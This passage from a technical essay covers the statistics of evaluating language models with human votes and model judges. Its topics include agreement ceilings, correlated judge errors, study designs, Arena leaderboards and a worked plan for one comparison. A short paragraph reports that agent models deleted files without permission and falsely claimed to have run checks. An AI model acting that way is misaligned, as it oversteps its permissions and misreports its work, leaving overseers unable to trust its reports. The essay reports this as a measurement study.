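| 75% | 50% | 1,000 |
| 85% | 70% | 1,667 |

When there are no ties, the largest share of human votes that a model judge can save equals the kappa between two people. If two Arena voters have a true kappa of about 0.2, even a perfect judge would save only about a fifth of the votes.

Chaganty, Mussmann and Liang (2018) derived this limit in *The price of debiasing automatic metrics in natural language evaluation*. They write the gain as

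data efficiency = (1 + γ) / (1 − r² + γ)

where r is the metric's correlation with the average human judgment of each item. γ is the variance between people judging the same item, divided by the variance of those averages across items. A data efficiency of 1.5 means that 100 human judgments do the work of 150. For a perfect metric, r is 1 and the formula becomes (1 + γ)/γ, so more disagreement means a smaller gain. At 66% agreement, γ is about 2.1 and the gain is at most 1.47, as in the table.

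In the data of Chaganty and colleagues, the metrics were a tighter limit than human disagreement. A perfect metric would have reached a data efficiency of at least 3.5, but the real ones ranged from 0.81 to 1.33, and values below 1 mean the metric made the estimate worse.

Human disagreement was the tighter limit in *Searching for a higher power in the human evaluation of MT* (Wei, Kocmi and Federmann, 2022). When crowdworkers rated translations into English, even a perfect metric would have had an efficiency of only 1.30, and a metric with a correlation of 0.5 would have had 1.06. For professional ratings of English–German translations, the paper reports an efficiency of 2.94 at a correlation of 0.2. The metric can't have produced that gain, because a correlation of 0.2 allows an efficiency of at most 1.04.

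Dorner and colleagues found another limit that applies when a judge evaluates a model at least as capable as itself. If the judge's agreement with the true verdicts is at least 50% but no higher than the model's true score, such as its accuracy or win rate, then ρ² is at most one half, so the judge saves at most half the human labels. Suppose a model fails 2% of its tasks, and the judge flags all those failures plus an equal number of good answers. The judge agrees with the true verdicts 98% of the time, but ρ² is only 0.49 because half the answers it flags are good.

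Contests between evenly matched models usually fall outside this theorem, since any useful judge has an agreement rate above the 50% win rate. But cutting the number of human votes needed in such a contest by more than half would take over 85% agreement with individual human votes, which is only possible if people agree with each other at least 75% of the time. When the researchers tested GPT-4 as a judge on MT-Bench, the possible saving was always below half. On MMLU, it exceeded half only when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B or, by a small margin, when the judge gave probabilities instead of definite answers. Larger savings are also possible on tasks where checking an answer is much easier than producing one.

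The correction adjusts the judge's win rate to match the preferences of the particular people who voted. If 25 raters cast the 500 human votes and their personal win rates vary by 10 points, as in the earlier example, the differences in their tastes still add a standard error of 2 points. Jha found that some judges agree more with crowdworkers than with experts, so the size of the correction also depends on which raters are chosen.

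### Panels of judges

Judge models often make the same mistakes, so using several cancels out fewer mistakes than expected. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families. The judges decided how pairs of sentences relate, for example whether one follows from the other. Each item had labels from 100 people, and a verdict counted as an error if it differed from the most common human label.

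On the main data set, the errors of two judges had an average correlation of 0.39. If k judges have errors with an average correlation φ, their average is as precise as that of

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

independent judges. For nine judges this gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) = 2.2. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise it above 1/0.39, or about 2.6. All nine judges were wrong together on 51 of 1,000 items, when fewer than one such item would be expected from independent errors. The panel was right on 72.0% of items and its best member on 71.8%. On two other sets of sentences, the best member beat the panel by 2.5 and 6.5 points.

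The pattern also held on RewardBench, a collection of answer pairs in which the better answer is known. There, the nine judges were equivalent to 2.0 independent votes. Asking the judges to reason step by step on the main data set raised the correlation. More sophisticated weighting of their votes closed at most 11% of the gap to independent voting.

The nine models were worth only two votes partly because some items are difficult. Kohli formed human panels by drawing ten labels per item at random from the pool of human labels, and found that these panels were worth 4.0 to 5.8 votes. The draws are independent by construction, so the panels fall short of ten votes only because people often depart from the majority on the same difficult items. It is therefore fairer to compare the models' two votes with the human panels' four to six than with nine. Difficulty can't explain the whole shortfall,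 though, since the models were worth only 2.7 votes even on items where at least 80% of people agreed.

Newer and more accurate model judges do not seem to make more independent errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 RewardBench pairs. Each was right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three judges count as only 1.4 independent votes. Judges from different companies shared about as many errors as three Gemini models did.

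Some of this correlation could come from wrong labels in the benchmark, since accurate judges will all appear to err on those items. If 4% of the labels were wrong and each judge independently erred on 4% of items, every judge would appear 92% accurate and their errors would have a correlation of 0.46. Hossain and colleagues found that flipping up to 10% of the labels hardly changed the correlation for their main panel of open models. But those judges were right only about 63% of the time, so a few wrong labels would affect their correlation much less than that of accurate judges.

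The effective number of votes measures how independent the judges are, not how accurate they are. Ten judges, made from five open models with two prompts each, had 3.8 effective votes on the same 400 pairs, but their majority was right only 60% of the time, counting ties as wrong. The three leading models had 1.4 effective votes, and their majority was right 93% of the time. Combining six leading models with five open ones gave 3.8 effective votes and 91.5% accuracy.

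Treating every judge's vote as independent also makes results look more certain than they are. Hossain and colleagues repeatedly drew 100 pairs of answers from one category of RewardBench, with ten judge votes on each pair. A test on all 1,000 votes found a significant difference in 79% of the samples, compared with 52% for a test that counted each pair once. In mathematics, the two tests disagreed at most 2% of the time.

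Errors on individual items partly average out when a study uses many prompts, but the judges' shared preference for one model's style does not. Suppose each judge's win rate is off by about 4 points, and the errors of any two judges have a correlation of 0.5. Averaging nine judges reduces the typical error to 3.0 points, and adding more similar judges would never bring it below 2.8.

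## Study designs that make smaller differences visible

The number of votes a study needs is inversely proportional to the square of the margin, so a design that doubles the observed margin needs only a quarter as many votes. That design saves money as long as each vote costs less than four times what it did in the original design.

However, some designs that widen the margin also change what the win rate measures. Suppose model A wins 52% of comparisons in a study. Better-trained raters might raise this to 52.5% because they make fewer mistakes. Harder prompts might raise it to 54% because the models really differ more on them, and asking only about accuracy might raise it to 56%. The 52.5% is a better estimate of the original preference, but the 54% applies only to hard prompts and the 56% only to accuracy.

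### Clearer instructions and screened raters

*Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (Kraus and Kroll, 2025) recommends reducing rater error through clear instructions, practice rounds, short sessions and a small pilot to find out why people disagree. The possible gain depends on how often raters make mistakes. If they mistakenly reverse one vote in ten, halving that rate cuts the number of votes needed by 21%, and eliminating it cuts the number by 36%. Practice alone may achieve much less, since it barely raised agreement in *How Annotation Trains Annotators*.

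Instructions to raters can also go too far. Kraus and Kroll recount a UCLA study of television violence in which the researchers worked hard to get raters to agree. The study put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the action series *Walker, Texas Ranger*, a grouping few viewers would make. Guidelines for preference votes carry the same risk when they set rules for matters of taste.

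Screening has a better-documented effect. In the blind product tests that Quirk's described, 170 consistent respondents gave as much precision as 375 unscreened ones. But finding those 170 took two judgments from each of 250 people, so the researchers collected 500 judgments to get the precision of 375. Screening is more likely to be worthwhile when each rater judges many items, because repeating ten items adds only 5% to a workload of 200. If screening removes people who don't care which answer they get, though, the results may no longer represent the product's users, since such people may be common among them.

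### Choices, ratings and strength of preference

People use rating scales differently, which adds an error to separate ratings that side-by-side choices avoid. Zhao, Lin and colleagues measured this error in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), using 15 experts and 150 Chinese paintings in three categories. Five experts judged the 50 paintings in each category on five qualities, such as composition and brush technique, both by rating every painting from 1 to 5 and by choosing between pairs.

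The choices produced more similar rankings. Kendall's W, which runs from 0 for no agreement between rankings to 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.795 for choices and 0.697 for ratings. With m raters, the average correlation between two people's rankings is

(mW − 1) / (m − 1)

which gives 0.74 for choices and 0.62 for ratings. By the Spearman–Brown formula, it would take about nine experts' ratings to match the reliability of five experts' choices.

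However, the experts made 45,900 choices and only 3,750 ratings, and even nine experts per category would have needed only 6,750 ratings. Zhao and colleagues report that choices kept their advantage when both formats used the same number of judgments, so fewer choices might have been enough. They had already halved the number of choices by comparing only 612 of the 1,225 possible pairs in each category. They estimate that this gives almost the same ranking as comparing every pair (a correlation of 0.986).

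A company that already collects side-by-side votes has this advantage, but it may still want some ratings, because a 50% win rate can mean that both models are excellent or that both are useless. Zhao and colleagues anchored the scores they derived from choices to paintings whose ratings the experts agreed on. The anchors reduced the difference between two methods of computing the scores from 0.282 to 0.157 points on the five-point scale.

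Raters can also state how strongly they prefer an answer. Scoring "much better" as 2 and "slightly better" as 1 may make a difference easier or harder to detect, depending on where the lead comes from. In both of these invented examples, A wins 55% of comparisons:

| Source of A's lead | A much better | A slightly better | B slightly better | B much better | Votes for 90% power, win rate | Votes for 90% power, graded score |
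|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong preferences | 24% | 31% | 29% | 16% | 1,050 | 700 |
| Slight preferences | 20% | 35% | 25% | 20% | 1,050 | 2,300 |

The graded score measures how much raters prefer A, while the win rate measures how often they do. Grades also bring back the problem that raters use scales differently, so one rater's "much better" may be another's "slightly better".

### Harder prompts

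Easy prompts produce more ties, so harder ones should widen the real gap between two models. Arena recommends its expert category, which contains the most demanding prompts, for telling leading models apart. But only 5.5% of Arena's prompts qualify. With so few votes, a model's margin over 50% has to be 4.3 times as large to give the same statistical power, so a model that wins 51% overall would have to win 54.3% on expert prompts.

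A paid study can commission expert prompts instead of filtering for them. If this raises the win rate from 52% to 54%, the votes needed fall from 6,570 to about 1,640, which saves money unless an expert's vote costs more than four times as much. However, the win rate may not rise. MT-Bench had expert judges and curated questions, yet its margins were no larger than Arena's. Hard tasks can also be hard to judge, as Hwang and colleagues found with experts who read long research reports.

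Choosing prompts *because* they separate models is riskier. LMSYS's *From Live Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (2024) introduced a method for building a benchmark from Chatbot Arena prompts. The benchmark was meant both to separate models and to reflect people's preferences in real use, but these aims can conflict. If model A beats model B in 60% of comparisons on one prompt in ten and 48% on the rest, A's overall win rate is 49.2%, so users slightly prefer B. A benchmark made only of the prompts where A does well would show A ahead after a few hundred votes.

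Weighting the results by real use corrects the mix but makes the overall win rate less precise. If half the votes go to the type that makes up a tenth of real use, matching the precision of a proportional sample takes 64% more votes.

Selecting prompts by their votes adds another error. If two equally good models are compared on 1,000 prompts with five votes each, and every vote is a coin toss, about 62 prompts will have unanimous votes by chance. If a researcher keeps only those prompts, the five votes on each are identical, and a test that treats them as independent will give a significant result 38% of the time instead of 5%. Collecting new votes on the selected prompts would remove this error, but the prompts would still be unrepresentative.

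### Separate criteria and checked answers

Asking about one quality at a time can reveal differences that cancel out in an overall vote. If model A wins 60% of comparisons on accuracy and 42% on tone, and both count equally, its overall win rate is 51%. Detecting that small overall lead takes about 26,300 votes, while detecting the difference in accuracy takes 263 and the difference in tone takes 411. But the separate results don't show which model people would choose, because that depends on how much they care about each quality.

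Averaging one rater's answers to several questions about the same comparison adds limited information because the answers tend to be correlated. In Prolific's HUMAINE study, one factor explained 65% of the variance in participants' five answers about each comparison. Even if A had the same margin on all five questions, averaging the answers would reduce the number of comparisons needed by only about a third.

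Agents carry out a task over many steps, and people can judge each step separately. *BrowserArena* collects votes on web-browsing agents along with feedback on individual steps. The feedback showed that agents repeatedly had trouble solving captchas, closing pop-up banners and going directly to web addresses. Wang, Wang and colleagues built a similar platform, Computer Agent Arena, which turns votes on computer-using agents into structured feedback. This kind of feedback can show why an agent lost, but reading every step takes longer than judging the final result.

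Raters also can't vote against errors they don't notice. Suppose model B makes a serious factual error on 6% of prompts and is otherwise equal to model A. If raters notice a third of the errors and always vote against them, A wins 51% of the votes. If a search tool or test results let raters catch every error, A wins 53%, and the study needs a ninth as many votes to detect the difference. Checking would be worthwhile even if it made each vote several times as expensive.

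There is some evidence from model judges that checking helps. Arena tested judges that operate an app before evaluating it, and using them to improve an app-building model's results raised the model's score from 55.4% to 75.5%. Human raters might benefit more or less than model judges. If a product's real users never check its answers, votes from raters with tools measure what those users would prefer if they were better informed, rather than what they actually prefer.

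### Fact checks and agent outcomes

Researchers can also measure outcomes directly and combine them with votes. In July 2026, Arena launched a leaderboard that does this with factual accuracy, after labelling over 2 million claims from about 170,000 comparisons. Arena fits votes and fact-check results in one Bradley–Terry model, with a default weight of 25% on factuality. If both cover the same comparisons, a model that wins 52% of votes but 40% of fact checks has a combined win rate of 0.75 × 52% + 0.25 × 40% = 49%. Arena chose the weight, and a different weight could reverse the order of two models.

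Arena's agent leaderboard, which opened in June 2026, uses no side-by-side votes. Arena assigns a random model to each session and records what happens while the agent writes code, researches a topic or does some other job. On each signal, a model's "net improvement" is

average outcome with this model − average outcome with a randomly chosen model

and the headline score averages the signals. The leaderboard began with five:

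| Signal | Definition in June 2026 | Possible error |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed success | The user's last click on "approve" or "disapprove" for a task | Users who don't click may differ from those who do |
| Praise or complaint | More messages with praise than with complaints | Some users complain less than others when a task fails |
| Steerability | The agent fixes a mistake and the user accepts the fix | Agents that make no mistakes earn no credit |
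| Bash recovery | Number of commands needed to recover from a failed one | Same problem, and the failure may not be the agent's fault |
| Tool hallucination | The agent calls a tool that doesn't exist | The task may succeed anyway |

Arena later corrected two of these signals. Since 30 September, steerability has covered every turn that Arena can judge, because the old version gave error-prone models more chances to pass. On 12 October, Arena replaced recovery time with failures per command. The old rules counted some correct tests and empty searches as failures and missed errors inside longer commands. A language model now identifies the failures. The new score could still favour an agent that splits its work into many trivial commands. On 18 November, Arena revised its signals again and introduced an overall Agent Arena Index.

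Random assignment makes the models' sessions comparable, but the comparison can still be biased if the model affects which sessions are counted. Suppose two models each succeed on 60% of tasks, and 10% of satisfied users click a feedback button. If 10% of dissatisfied users also click with the first model but only 5% do with the second, the success rates among sessions with a click are 60% and 75%. Collecting more sessions would not remove this false difference.

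Missing clicks also reduce precision. Arena recorded 128,244 agent sessions in one week. If these were split equally among 27 models, the smallest reliably detectable difference in success rates near 50% would be about 3.3 percentage points, equivalent to a win rate of 51.7%. If only one session in ten had a click, it would be about 10 points.

Arena's Alignment Index, published in October 2026, counts failures that users may never notice. Arena compared 27 models over 90,000 real sessions, looking for signs such as unauthorized actions, false attribution and deceptive completion. Even leading models deleted files without permission or claimed to have run checks they hadn't.

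With about 3,300 sessions per model, a study has a better than 90% chance of distinguishing a failure rate of 1% from one of 2%, a difference that would barely affect a win rate.

Errors in labelling failures shrink this difference, just as voting errors shrink a win rate. If a detector catches 80% of failures but also flags 2% of clean sessions, the two rates appear as 2.8% and 3.6%. The detector could also be biased towards some models. In a separate study, Arena found that model judges chose their own responses 70% more often than humans chose them.

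How many times researchers repeat a test also affects the result. On 3 December 2026, Arena released a safety leaderboard for agents built on 15 open-weight models, according to 凤凰网科技's *首份AI智能体安全榜出炉* (2026), a Chinese news report. Each model received 735 dangerous requests five times, and other models judged whether it complied. On average, the models complied in 15% of runs but complied at least once with 28.8% of the requests.

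MiniMax M3.1 Flash, the most compliant model, complied in 44.2% of runs and at least once in five runs for 68.3% of requests. If its runs had been independent and every request equally likely to succeed, the second figure would have been 95%. The gap shows that the model consistently refused some requests and consistently accepted others. Under the beta-binomial model, five runs of the same request give only about as much information about its average compliance rate as 1.6 runs of different requests.

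### A plan for one comparison

Suppose a company wants to know whether its customers prefer a new model, A, to its current one, B. Before collecting any votes, it decides that a margin of 3 points would justify the switch. It draws prompts at random from real use, and customers vote on pairs of answers shown in random left–right order.

The company first runs a pilot with 100 items and 40 raters. Each rater judges ten items, so every item gets four votes. A week later, each rater judges three of those items again with the answers in the opposite order. This takes 520 judgments in total. The pilot is too small to estimate the margin, but it can reveal unclear instructions and show how much raters disagree.

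Suppose 20% of votes are ties and that, among decisive votes, two raters agree 64% of the time (give or take about 5 points) and people repeat their own choice 82% of the time. The noise ceiling is then between 64% and 76%. About half of the disagreement comes from stable differences between people, since (0.82 − 0.64) / (1 − 0.64) = 0.5. If every changed answer was a slip, raters voted against their own preference one time in ten, so perfect training could cut the votes needed by at most 36%. The reduction would probably be smaller, because some people may have changed their answers out of indifference.

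The company then plans the main study. It assumes that raters' personal win rates have a standard deviation of 10 points, because ten votes per person are too few to measure this well. The 40 pilot raters could never reliably detect a margin below 5.1 points, so it recruits 300 new raters and gives each of them 12 new prompts. With 20% ties, the variance in squared percentage points is

100/300 + 1,900/3,600 = 0.86

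The standard error is 0.93 points, so the smallest margin the study can detect with 90% power is 3.24 × 0.93 = 3.0 points. For a prompt type that makes up a quarter of the prompts, that margin rises to about 5 points, so the company chooses in advance which types to analyze. It also sets its rules for excluding careless raters before seeing which model the raters prefer, and asks raters to flag dangerous or false answers separately.

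If A receives 1,516 wins, 720 ties and 1,364 losses, its win rate is 52.1%, counting each tie as half a win, with a 95% interval from 50.3% to 53.9%. The company should report these counts and the interval, how it recruited and excluded raters, where the prompts came from, and the smallest margin the study could detect. It should also report the pilot's agreement rate, test–retest consistency and ceiling range, the results for each planned prompt type, and the number of flagged answers.

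This result shows that customers prefer A on average, but not that the margin reaches 3 points. If A had won 50.2%, the interval would run from 48.4% to 52.0%. The company could then report that it had ruled out a 3-point advantage, which is more useful than "no significant difference".
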